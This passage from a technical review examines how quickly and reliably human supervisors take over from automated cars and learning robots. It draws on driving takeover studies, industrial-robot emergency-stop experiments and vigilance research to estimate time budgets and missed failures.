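Driving researchers usually measure the time budget from the request to the collision, or to the point where the automation stops working. To avoid harm, the driver has to respond before this budget runs out. Suppose a car at 120 km/h issues a request 7 s before it would hit a stationary obstacle, and that it can brake at 8 m/s² (an illustrative value). Braking to a stop takes 69 m, so the driver has to start within 4.9 s. The other 2.1 s of the budget are needed for braking.

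Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments with distracted drivers, but Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed figure suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and set

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the maneuver without panicking. Liang and colleagues subtract the takeover times in earlier studies from the time budgets those studies recommended and get a mean buffer of 6.00 s, compared with a mean takeover time of 2.65 s.

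The 6 s figure partly reflects which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that compares 4 s with 7 s and recommends 7 s does not show that 6 s would be too short. An experiment that varied the buffer from 3 to 6 s found that 4 s was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate.

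Liang and colleagues also propose that the relation between time budget and outcome is shaped like an upside-down U. If the budget is much shorter than the driver needs, the driver overreacts or crashes. Outcomes improve as the budget grows, then level off and slowly decline. The decline is mainly in comfort and efficiency, although drivers may also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues drew this hypothesis from the literature and recommend simulator experiments to measure the curve.

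The rising half of the curve also applies to robots. But in human gating the system issues no takeover request that could be moved earlier, so the extra time has to come from slowing the robot, increasing distance or narrowing the permitted set.

### Regaining control takes longer than taking hold of the controls

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, when the driver may not yet understand the situation. In the emergency experiment, Zeeb and colleagues grouped drivers by how they had divided their gaze between the road and the task. Drivers who had monitored the road poorly got their hands and feet into position as quickly as the others, but they intervened later and more often did the wrong thing. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that thinking determines takeover time more than movement does.

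Their next study, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), measured how well people drove after taking over. Of the 79 drivers, 68 wrote emails, read news or watched videos while the car drove, and 11 had no side task. In the most informative of the four takeovers, the lane markings faded in a curve and the car gave the driver 4 s before switching off its automation. As soon as the driver intervened or the 4 s ran out, a side wind pushed the car to the left for 10 s.

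The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they put their hands on the wheel, which took about 1.5 s, but their steering did differ. Over the 10 s of wind, drivers without a task were on average 0.20 m from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.28 m for those who had been reading and 0.29 m for those who had been watching a video. Drivers who rated their task as very distracting steered about as well as those who rated it as barely distracting.

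Thirty-seven percent of the drivers neither steered nor braked within the 4 s. The share was almost the same among drivers with no side task, but that figure is imprecise because there were only 11 of them. Many of the drivers who did not steer or brake probably had their hands on the wheel already, and would have counted as taking over in time in an experiment that measured only the time to first contact.

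In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) found that for up to 15 s after a takeover request, drivers in real cars looked at the road ahead less than they did in ordinary manual driving.

HG-DAgger records the supervisor's actions from the moment of takeover, so the learner is also taught from the supervisor's first seconds of control. If supervisors need several seconds before they can control the robot steadily, the least reliable examples will be those recorded just after the learner's mistake, where good examples are most needed. A supervisor who was already watching should settle faster than a driver who was reading the news, but the supervisor's controls may be much harder to master than a steering wheel.

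### Seeing the hazard without acting

A person can also watch a hazard approach and do nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver was responsible for supervising a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments without any warning, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

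Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the videos of these 76 drivers. The "automation" was a safety driver hidden in the back seat, and the stationary car was an inflatable dummy. The participants knew they had to supervise and that the system might not handle objects in the lane. If they looked away too long or too often, a message told them to look ahead. The object first came into view about 11 s before the car would reach it, but the vehicle in front then hid it until about 3 s before impact. The participants' car neither braked nor gave a warning.

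All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road in the last 2 s, so the drivers who crashed had not simply missed the object. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Moving their hands faster would not have helped these drivers. Keeping hands on the wheel in advance did not help either, and 9 of the 30 drivers required to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

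After the drive, participants rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the object. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, typically about 7.5 s before they reached the object. But the median low-trust driver started steering 1.9 s before reaching it, and the median high-trust driver only 1.1 s before. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who expect the car to act will let it get closer to the object before they conclude that something is wrong.

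Drivers rated their trust after the event, so a crash or near miss may have influenced their ratings. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not a causal one. A track with a dummy car and no other traffic may also have felt less dangerous than a road.

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) used the same scenario but had the car issue a takeover request either 18 s or 9 s before the potential collision. Pipkorn's thesis reports that no one crashed in the version with a request. The request came before the vehicle in front moved aside, so drivers could be back in control by the time they had to avoid the object. It also removed any doubt about who was responsible. The result therefore shows the value of an early and clear handover, but a last-moment alarm might achieve much less.

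People also react more slowly when supervising a car than when driving it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study with pedestrian hazards, supervising drivers made their first relevant maneuver later, and closer to a collision, than manual drivers. Measuring an operator's reaction time while they steer a robot would therefore underestimate how long the same person would need to take over from a learner.

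### What carries over to robot supervision

Zhang and colleagues' model gives a rough starting point for a supervisor's takeover time. It predicts 2.15 s for their most common type of experiment, in which a driver with a visual task hears an urgent request from a Level 3 car. The predicted time falls to about 1.5 s if the driver is instead supervising a Level 2 car with no other task, but rises to about 1.8 s if there is also no request. On these figures, a supervisor who gets no request still takes over faster than a distracted driver who gets one.

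The estimate is uncertain because only 34 of the 520 values came from conditions without a request. Studies with the same conditions also differ from each other, typically by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 s. The estimate also excludes drivers who did not respond, such as those who watched the garbage bag until they hit it.

Even so, 1.8 s is long compared with many robots' time budgets. In the earlier example of an arm half a metre from a shelf, the supervisor had just under 2 s to take over at 0.25 m/s, slightly more than the predicted mean. But if takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, about a third of takeovers will come too late, even with no equipment delay, and one in 20 will take more than 3.5 s. At 1 m/s, the supervisor had only 0.4 s, so almost no takeover will be in time unless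 the supervisor acts before the arm visibly goes wrong.

Drivers sometimes take over before the car requests it. In another of the takeovers that Zeeb and colleagues staged in 2016, the lane ended at a construction site, and the car slowed down about a kilometre before it issued the request. Four of the 11 drivers without a side task took over before the request, compared with almost none of those who were reading or watching a video. An undistracted supervisor can notice similar cues from a robot, such as an arm slowing or pausing before a bad grasp, but would get no such cue from an arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong cup.

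Robot supervisors also have more practice than most participants in these studies, because they may take over dozens of times in a session. But subtracting the full second that practice saved in the simulators from the 1.8 s would be wrong, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so the 1.8 s already reflects some practice.

The controls could make robot supervisors faster or slower than drivers. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, so a supervisor with a finger on a stop button has a shorter distance to move. But stopping an arm is much simpler than steering it out of trouble. Zeeb and colleagues' drivers had held a licence for more than 20 years on average, so they already knew how to use their controls. Someone who guides a robot hand through a headset may have had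 only a few days of training, and may have to match the robot's position before taking control.

A robot's mistakes can also be harder to recognise than a hazard on the road. Drivers know what a stationary car in their lane means, but a gripper a centimetre off its target may be about to fail or to correct itself. The simulator times start when the danger is obvious, so they don't include the time a supervisor needs to tell whether the robot is failing.

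The stakes also differ between driving and robot learning. Many robot mistakes result in only a dropped block or a badly folded shirt, so the supervisor has little reason to hurry. Without the term for urgency, the same model predicts a takeover time of 2.9 s instead of 1.8 s. A slow takeover on a harmless task is weak evidence of how fast the same person would be if the arm were heading for someone's hand. But if the supervisor does not realise that a mistake is dangerous, the slower figure applies.

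The supervisor's trust is likely to change during training. At first the robot fails so often that its supervisor expects trouble and stays ready, much like the drivers with low trust. After several rounds of training, the robot may work for half an hour without a mistake, as the car on the test track did. The supervisor then has good reason to expect the robot to handle the next problem by itself, even if their attention has not declined over the long watch. The test-track results suggest that takeovers could become slower, or fail to happen, just as the robot starts to look reliable.

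## Experiments on when people step in to correct a robot

In the 1980s and early 1990s, safety engineers measured how quickly a person watching an industrial arm could stop it when it moved unexpectedly. Participants knew what the fault would look like and had to stop the arm at once. Three studies from 2026 timed people who decided for themselves when a robot needed help, and some of them saw a problem and chose to wait.

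### Stopping an arm that moves unexpectedly

Technicians often program an industrial arm by standing next to it and moving it with a hand-held controller called a teach pendant. If they press the wrong button, the arm may move towards them. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes a 1984 experiment in which Sugimoto and colleagues staged this kind of unexpected approach. The 11 participants pressed a button that should have raised the arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 s on average to stop it. The mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 s, so the standard deviation was about 0.45 s, nearly as large as the mean.

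Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s as the automatic speed for programming. At that speed, an arm covers about 20 cm in 1.42 s, and a technician's face may be only 20 to 30 cm away. American and international standards allowed 25 cm/s, at which the arm would travel 36 cm in the same time.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary" and ran a pilot experiment. Nine men watched a robot arm move to a target position and back 20 to 30 times in a row. On three of these trips, chosen at random, the arm went past the target and the men had to hit a stop button.

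| Arm speed | Reaction time | Distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | about 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the speed did not triple the distance, because people reacted faster to the faster arm. The distance rose in a straight line, which works out at roughly

distance = 3.5 cm + 0.16 s × speed.

One reading is that people could recognise the fault only once the arm was about 3.5 cm past the target, and then needed another 0.16 s to respond. A slow arm takes longer to cover those 3.5 cm, so people seem to react more slowly because the fault takes longer to become noticeable. Both figures are only approximate, since 0.16 s is a very short time to notice a fault and press a button.

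In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) measured only how long the hand took to reach the stop button. Twelve young men watched a robot arm for erratic movements, then moved a hand from a touch pad to the stop button on a pendant. The movement took 0.11 to 0.17 s on average, depending on the button's size and position, so the best design saved only about 0.06 s over the worst.

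Reaction time depends more on what else the person is doing. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, had people press a hand-held button when a stationary robot arm started to move. When they only watched the arm, four people in their early twenties took 0.24 s on average and nine people aged 64 to 75 took 0.26 s. When they also read numbers aloud from a screen, the averages rose to 0.31 s for the younger group and 0.38 s for the older group. People with a hand resting on the arm responded faster than those who relied on sight. In a preliminary experiment, people who had to listen for the motors missed 30% of the starts from half a metre away and 50% from 1.5 m.

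Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, also found that the arm travelled further when the person had a demanding second task, when the light was dim, or when the movement began at the edge of the person's vision. He recommended a speed limit of 17 cm/s for work near a robot, unless the robot had a switch that stopped it when the person let go.

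People are poor judges of how much distance they need. In another experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, Nagamachi asked students to stand as close as they safely could to an approaching robot arm. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s, which left 0.42 s before contact. At 14 cm/s the students stood 1.3 cm away, which left 0.09 s, less time than the average participant in any of these experiments needed to press a button.

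The average reaction times, roughly a quarter to half a second, are much shorter than the 1.8 s predicted from the driving data for a supervisor who gets no request. They are close to a lower limit, because participants knew that a fault was coming, usually within a minute or so, and only had to press a button, whereas a robot supervisor may have to steer. Fukaya found that responses slowed when the wait exceeded two minutes, even if people had nothing else to do. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots*, a 1987 conference paper, suggests that the greater problem may be whether a busy technician notices the movement at all.

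### Giving a stuck robot time to free itself

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) let supervisors decide when to intervene. They showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience of AI and robotics, and five had substantial experience, in some cases with this simulator. In each recording, the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could intervene once by marking a place for the robot to drive to, which ended the run.

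Jiang and colleagues timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at a planned failure point for 10 s. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until closer to that moment. If the times are in seconds, the published analysis of variance implies a gap of roughly a minute and a standard deviation within groups of more than a minute and a half. Reflexes do not differ by that much, so the variation must come mainly from what people regarded as a problem and how long they were willing to watch it.

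The reasons participants gave support this. Novices mostly cited obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 s because the robot sometimes worked out a solution in that time. An experienced participant gave the robot time to explore and stepped in only when its route became inefficient. After another recording, the same person thought the robot might have corrected itself if given a little more time. In these cases of deliberate waiting, the supervisor had seen the problem and held back to give the robot a chance to solve it.

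Waiting seemed to help. Jiang and colleagues continued each simulation from the point of intervention and measured how much of the tunnel the robot then explored. It explored more after help from the two more experienced groups than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' interventions made no significant difference. But the experienced participants also chose better places to send the robot, whereas novices sometimes directed it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle, so timing does not explain all of the improvement. In one recording, the robot did better alone than with human help.

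The group difference is less certain than the significance tests suggest, because only five participants were experienced and the analysis treats all 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four. Participants also had little reason to hurry, since the only consequence of the simulated robot getting stuck in a tunnel was lost time.

### Takeovers after progress stalls

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded supervisors while a robot was learning. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, such as picking up a can and putting it in its place. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single time steps), and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

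To judge how well the robot was doing at each step, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate, stronger policy for each task and used it to estimate the value V(s) of every state s. The robot earned a reward only for finishing the task, and the reward shrank by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it took. The value of a state is therefore roughly

V(s) = γⁿ,

where n is the smallest number of steps needed to finish from there. The value rises as the robot gets closer to success and levels off when it stalls.

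For every participant, the robot had made less progress over the preceding k steps, V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ), before takeovers than at other times. Its actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as at other times, relative to the best available action. These results do not fit the assumption, often made in earlier simulations of human supervisors, that a person intervenes in response to a bad action.

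Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model of a supervisor:

chance of intervening = α if V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise.

The researchers set α and β from how often people intervened in the recorded data. They tried every window k from 1 to 32 steps and a range of thresholds δ from −0.5 to 0.5, then kept the pair that best predicted real interventions. They used the same settings for all participants and tasks.

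They tested the model against two alternatives, one that intervenes at random as often as people do and one that responds to poor actions:

| Model | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Poor action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress model did best, but more than four out of five of its predicted interventions were wrong. This may be partly because it doesn't account for how long a supervisor waits before stepping in. If a supervisor watches a stalled robot for 20 steps before taking over, the model may predict an intervention at every step. The scores may also be slightly too high, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning data and the test data as held out but do not say that they were different.

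The second check tested whether the model could replace human supervisors when researchers compare learning methods. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the simulated supervisor did the same. The methods ranked in the same order by final success rate under human and simulated supervision. This result suggests the model is useful for choosing a method, but it is weak evidence on timing, because a simulated supervisor could step in at the wrong moments and still produce the right ranking.

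The main finding, that progress stalls before a takeover, could reflect deliberate waiting, slow reactions or both. A supervisor who needs a second to respond to a bad action will take over many steps after it. By then the robot's current action may look good, even though the value has been flat or falling since the mistake. The task may also have contributed, because participants were asked to intervene when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress.

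In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from finishing the task than when the person took over. A supervisor who waits until the last moment to take over may not have time for such a setback.

### Corrections near the end of a movement

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), 120 people each watched a physical robot arm place blocks in matching coloured holes 64 times during an hour-long session. They could take hold of the arm and move it whenever they liked. They believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for each success, but the experimenters had planned its movements in advance, including some that ended slightly off target or at the wrong hole. Participants made 3,585 corrections in total.

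Participants often waited until the robot arm had almost finished its planned movement before correcting it. Wang and colleagues grouped corrections by how much of the movement the robot had completed, and the first group covered everything up to 70%. They did not analyse earlier cut-offs separately because early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data.

Some of this delay may have been deliberate waiting, but the errors also became visible late. An arm heading for a point a centimetre from the right hole looks much like one heading for the hole until it is nearly there. A person who corrects it then may have reacted promptly to the first clear sign of the error. Faster reflexes or less patience would not have led to a much earlier correction.

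To predict when people would step in, Wang and colleagues described each planned movement by seven features at every time step. Some compared the arm's position and direction with a smooth or direct path to the correct hole. Others measured how steadily it moved, how clearly its motion revealed where it was going, how far it still had to go and how efficient its path was. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, then estimated F(t), the probability that the person would have intervened by time t. The probability of an intervention at time step t itself is

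P(t) = F(t) − F(t − 1).

The network predicted interventions better with all seven features than with efficiency alone, which is the usual basis for such models. It detected corrections less well when the data included the latest ones. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most predictions, which suggests that people pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has to go.

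A robot could not use this network as is to predict a takeover, because the features depend on which hole is correct, and a robot heading for the wrong hole lacks that information. Wang and colleagues also split the data by movement rather than by person, so the network may have learned the habits of people it was later tested on.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes when it needed no help. In contrast, the test-track drivers who trusted their car stepped in later. People may have corrected the more competent robot sooner because an error stands out more when the rest of the movement is good. The incentives also differed, since correcting the arm was easy and participants believed it would protect their bonus.

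### How long a supervisor can afford to wait

Let u be the delay that the supervisor and the equipment cannot avoid, and w the time that the supervisor chooses to wait after recognising the problem. A takeover comes in time only if u + w is less than the time budget B, so the longest safe wait is

w = B − u.

For a robot that is stuck in a tunnel or hovering over a table, B may be many minutes, and waiting 10 or 20 s only delays the task. The arm in the earlier example was half a metre from a shelf and moving at 0.25 m/s, which left just under 2 s. With an unavoidable delay of 0.8 s, the supervisor could wait 1.2 s at most. At 1 m/s, the supervisor would have no time to wait.

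Force can shorten the time a supervisor has to step in as much as speed can. An arm that has stopped because it is pressing against an object may look stuck while it crushes the object, so the supervisor should not treat it like an arm that has paused in mid-air.

A paused robot is safe to approach only until it moves again. Helander and Karwan list five reasons an industrial robot may stop, including a malfunction, a programmed condition and the end of its work, and say that even experienced operators have trouble telling them apart. In another of Nagamachi's experiments, students judged a pause of 3 or 4 s long enough to reach under the arm and pick up a dropped part. Nagamachi considered this unsafe, although Helander and Karwan suspect that the laboratory setting encouraged the students to give that answer.

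Helander and colleagues' model of emergency stops helps to explain why experience may lengthen the wait. It borrows from signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether ambiguous evidence means that something has happened. The supervisor should intervene once the evidence is C times as likely from a failing robot as from a working one, where

C = (1 − p)/p × s/f.

Here p is the probability that the robot is failing, s is how much better it is to leave a working robot alone than to stop it, and f is how much better it is to stop a failing robot than to leave it alone.

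Suppose s and f are equal. A novice who thinks half of all pauses are real failures has a C of 1 and should act as soon as failure looks more likely than not. An experienced supervisor who knows that four out of five pauses end by themselves has a C of 4 and needs stronger evidence, which comes mostly from how long the robot stays stuck. But if missing a failure would be 20 times as bad as stopping a working robot, the same supervisor's C falls to 0.2, and a slight suspicion is enough to act on.

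Helander and colleagues note that people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends, and that pressure to keep a production line moving can make them too reluctant to stop a robot. A supervisor who has learned to wait through harmless pauses could therefore wait too long to stop a dangerous movement.

Experience could also shorten u, because someone who knows the robot recognises trouble sooner. None of the three 2026 studies measured when supervisors first noticed a problem, so their results cannot show how much of the delay was u and how much was w. The test-track videos came closer to separating the two, since trusting and distrustful drivers showed surprise at about the same time but steered at different times. An experimenter could try to separate them in robot supervision by asking supervisors to press one key when they notice a problem and another when they take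 over.

The 2026 studies also provide little evidence about emergencies. Two used simulated robots and the third used blocks, and in all three a failure usually meant that the task was not completed. Supervisors who train robots on tasks like these get a lot of practice at waiting but rarely have to stop a fast arm.

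## Experiments on attention during long watches

The delays in the previous sections apply to people who noticed that something was wrong. As a long watch goes on, people notice fewer of the rare events they are looking for. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

### Mackworth's clock

The British scientist Norman Mackworth began to study this decline in attention during the Second World War, when it affected radar operators. In his best-known experiment, people watched a clock hand that moved in steps and had to report an occasional double step. He found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

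Later researchers tried to find out what changes in the observer. After an hour of watching a gripper close on hundreds of blocks, a few of them off-centre, a supervisor may miss a bad grip because it no longer looks different from a good one (a loss of sensitivity). The supervisor may also see the difference but want stronger evidence before stepping in (a stricter criterion), or may be thinking about something else (a lapse).

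These explanations are hard to tell apart. A 1995 meta-analysis found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that most people in these experiments raise hardly any false alarms, even at the start. If their criterion becomes stricter, their false alarms can hardly fall further, so only their correct detections drop, and the usual formulas count this as lost sensitivity. When one team reanalysed a large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some of the measured loss is an artefact but that researchers should not dismiss it altogether.

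The distinction affects which remedies could help a robot supervisor. A better camera angle makes a bad grip easier to recognise, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped paying attention. A supervisor with a stricter criterion may still take over, but only once the evidence is stronger, and in a recording this delay would look like deliberate waiting.

### Watching an automated car for 40 minutes

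Supervising a partly automated car is closer to human gating than watching a clock is. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever a vehicle at an intersection had stopped in a dangerous position, a hazard the automation could not detect. According to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the 22 young adults were catching 30% fewer hazards by the end of the drive than at the start, and their reactions had generally slowed. They described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

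Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, ran a larger experiment and found a much smaller decline. They told 117 participants that they were helping to train an automated vehicle. The participants watched a 45-minute video of a drive in which an oncoming vehicle passed about every two seconds, and they had to press the space bar when one crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 vehicles, 68 did so. Responses that took more than five seconds counted as misses.

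| Part of the drive | Hazards detected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 98.7% | 1.03 s |
| Second quarter | 96.6% | 1.05 s |
| Third quarter | 93.4% | 1.12 s |
| Last quarter | 93.8% | 1.11 s |

The share of hazards that people missed rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%, while mean response time rose by only 8%. Most of the decline in performance came in the first half hour, as in Mackworth's experiments.

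The two experiments found declines of different sizes, probably in part because their hazards differed. A car crossing the centre line is easy to notice, whereas the drivers in the 2018 experiment had to judge whether a stationary car was in a dangerous position. Some robot failures, such as a dropped block, are as obvious as the crossing car. Noticing that a gripper is a centimetre off its target is more like judging the stationary car's position, so the larger decline may be the better guide for precise work.

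### Overload, boredom and wandering thoughts

Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. They predict that a supervisor's attention will fade faster with several robots or camera views to check, and that any extra job will make the decline worse.

According to underload theories, supervisors become less alert and stop engaging with the task because too little happens. If so, a robot that rarely fails would be the hardest to supervise, and giving the supervisor a small extra task should help.

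Other researchers emphasise mind-wandering, in which the supervisor still has enough attention for the job but gives more and more of it to unrelated thoughts. Such a person could look straight at a failing robot without noticing the failure, and a short interruption might bring their attention back.

Mishler and Chen designed their experiment to test overload against underload. One group had no extra task. Two other groups answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions during the drive, one group on general knowledge (such as whether January is the first month of the year) and the other on the road scene (such as the current speed limit). The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of hazards over the whole drive, compared with 94.5% in each of the other two groups.

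Neither a pure overload theory nor a pure underload theory fits this result, because an extra task improved detection but the questions about the road did not help. Mishler and Chen suggest that both kinds of question re-engaged people, but that looking for the answer on the road competed with looking for hazards. They conclude that depleted attention and disengagement both contribute. Neither kind of question significantly reduced the slowing of responses.

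Other evidence points more to overload. Mishler and Chen describe a 2019 follow-up by Greenlee's team in which drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles appeared more often or in less predictable places. It is also unclear whether partial automation leaves drivers with too little to do. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on workload as mixed. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still treat the cause of the vigilance decrement as an open question in *Advances in vigilance research*.

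A supervisor's workload is also likely to change as the robot learns. Early in training, frequent takeovers break up the watch and keep the supervisor busy. Later, the supervisor may sit through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, so the underload theories become more relevant.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

People miss rare events more often than common ones, even in short sessions. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether they had seen a hazard. Half of the clips contained a hazard in one session, and only 4% did in another session on a different day. People missed hazards more than twice as often in the 4% session. The effect grew as hazards became rarer, down to 1% of clips, and telling people about it in advance did not help.

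Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with danger ratings of the same clips from 48 other drivers. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall. But when they received feedback after every clip, they still missed at least twice as many of the most dangerous quarter at 4% prevalence as at 50%.

The size of the effect depended on feedback. Song and Wolfe calculated how dangerous a clip had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people to call it a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 if people were told after each clip whether they were right, by 0.23 if they were told only about the hazards they had missed, and by 0.13 if they were told nothing. A robot supervisor's feedback is similar to the middle case, because supervisors see the robot drop the block when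 they overlook a failure, but never find out whether it would have recovered when they take over.

The threshold formula in the previous section helps explain why people respond this way. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the required strength of evidence, C, is 1 when half of the clips contain a hazard and 24 when 4% do. To give as many correct answers as possible, a person should therefore say "hazard" less readily when hazards are rare. This habit is dangerous when a robot is near a person's hand, because a miss is then far worse than an unnecessary takeover.

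A robot that fails less often can be safer even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot fails in 10% of its attempts and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, 10 failures go unnoticed. If training cuts the failure rate to 1% and the supervisor then misses 25% of the failures, an average of 2.5 go unnoticed. The total falls by three-quarters even though each remaining failure is 2.5 times as likely to go unnoticed. The total would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the failure rate fell.

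### Trust in a reliable machine

A supervisor may also check a machine less when it performs consistently well. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system whose reliability was either constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than those with the variable one. The researchers attributed this to complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that seems to work.

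The difference appeared only when people had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Someone whose only task is to watch a single arm may therefore be less prone to complacency than the operator in Zhai and colleagues' system, who looks after twelve robots.

The decline can appear even when there is only one failure to detect. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports an experiment in which the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. In two of the three versions of the task, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. In the third, people did equally well in both periods.

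*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually. Among the test-track drivers described earlier, those who crashed had seen the object and expected the car to deal with it. A supervisor who trusts the robot may therefore fail to notice a problem, or may notice it and leave it to the robot.

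### The cost of a missed failure

A takeover in time requires the supervisor to notice the failure and then to act quickly enough:

chance of a timely takeover = chance of noticing × chance of acting within the budget after noticing.

Take the supervisor from the earlier calculation, whose delay had a mean of 1.0 s, a standard deviation of 0.5 s and a log-normal distribution. With a budget of 2 s, 95.6% of this supervisor's responses come in time. If they notice 95% of failures, the chance of a timely takeover is 0.95 × 0.956, or 91%. If they notice 80%, it falls to 76%, although the response times are exactly the same. Out of 200 failures, the number without a timely takeover is as follows:

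| Time budget | Supervisor notices 95% | Supervisor notices 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 87 | 105 |
| 1.5 s | 36 | 62 |
| 2.0 s | 18 | 47 |
| 3.0 s | 11 | 41 |
| 4.6 s | 10 | 40 |

Slowing the robot to lengthen the budget from 2.0 to 4.6 s removes nearly all the slow responses but none of the misses. Comparing only average response times would show no difference between the two supervisors.

The same method can roughly separate the effects of slower responses and poorer detection. If the response times in Mishler and Chen's experiment follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, and the budget is 2 s, the chance of a timely response falls from about 94% in the first quarter of the drive to 87% in the last. Slower responses alone would have lowered it by 2 percentage points, and poorer detection alone by nearly 5.

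When a robot fails gradually, the supervisor may get more than one chance to notice. With two independent chances of 80% each, they would notice 96% of failures. The true figure is probably lower, because someone lost in thought at the first moment may still be distracted a second later. The supervisor will eventually notice a robot that stays stuck in a tunnel, so missing it at first only delays their response, but they get no second chance with an arm that hits a shelf within two seconds.

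People also tend to miss more signals when they respond slowly. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people were best at detecting signals when they responded fastest. Combining a detection rate from the end of a watch with response times from the beginning would therefore overstate the supervisor's performance.

### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the decline?

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that psychologists and designers create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to monitor something dull. Hancock sees the decline as a sensible adaptation to bad conditions rather than a loss of capacity, and compares it to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment. He thinks designers should fix the displays and the work instead of blaming the operator.

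It is also unclear how well the classic experiments represent driving. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic vigilance task, such as rare signals and a prolonged watch, and looked for them in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving. Tasks in which both the signal and the response belonged to normal driving had on average only 36% of the features, while another 46% were unspecified in the publications. Real driving includes traffic, curves and changing scenery, and Kosovicheva and colleagues cite evidence that visual variety reduces the decline in vigilance during monotonous simulated drives.

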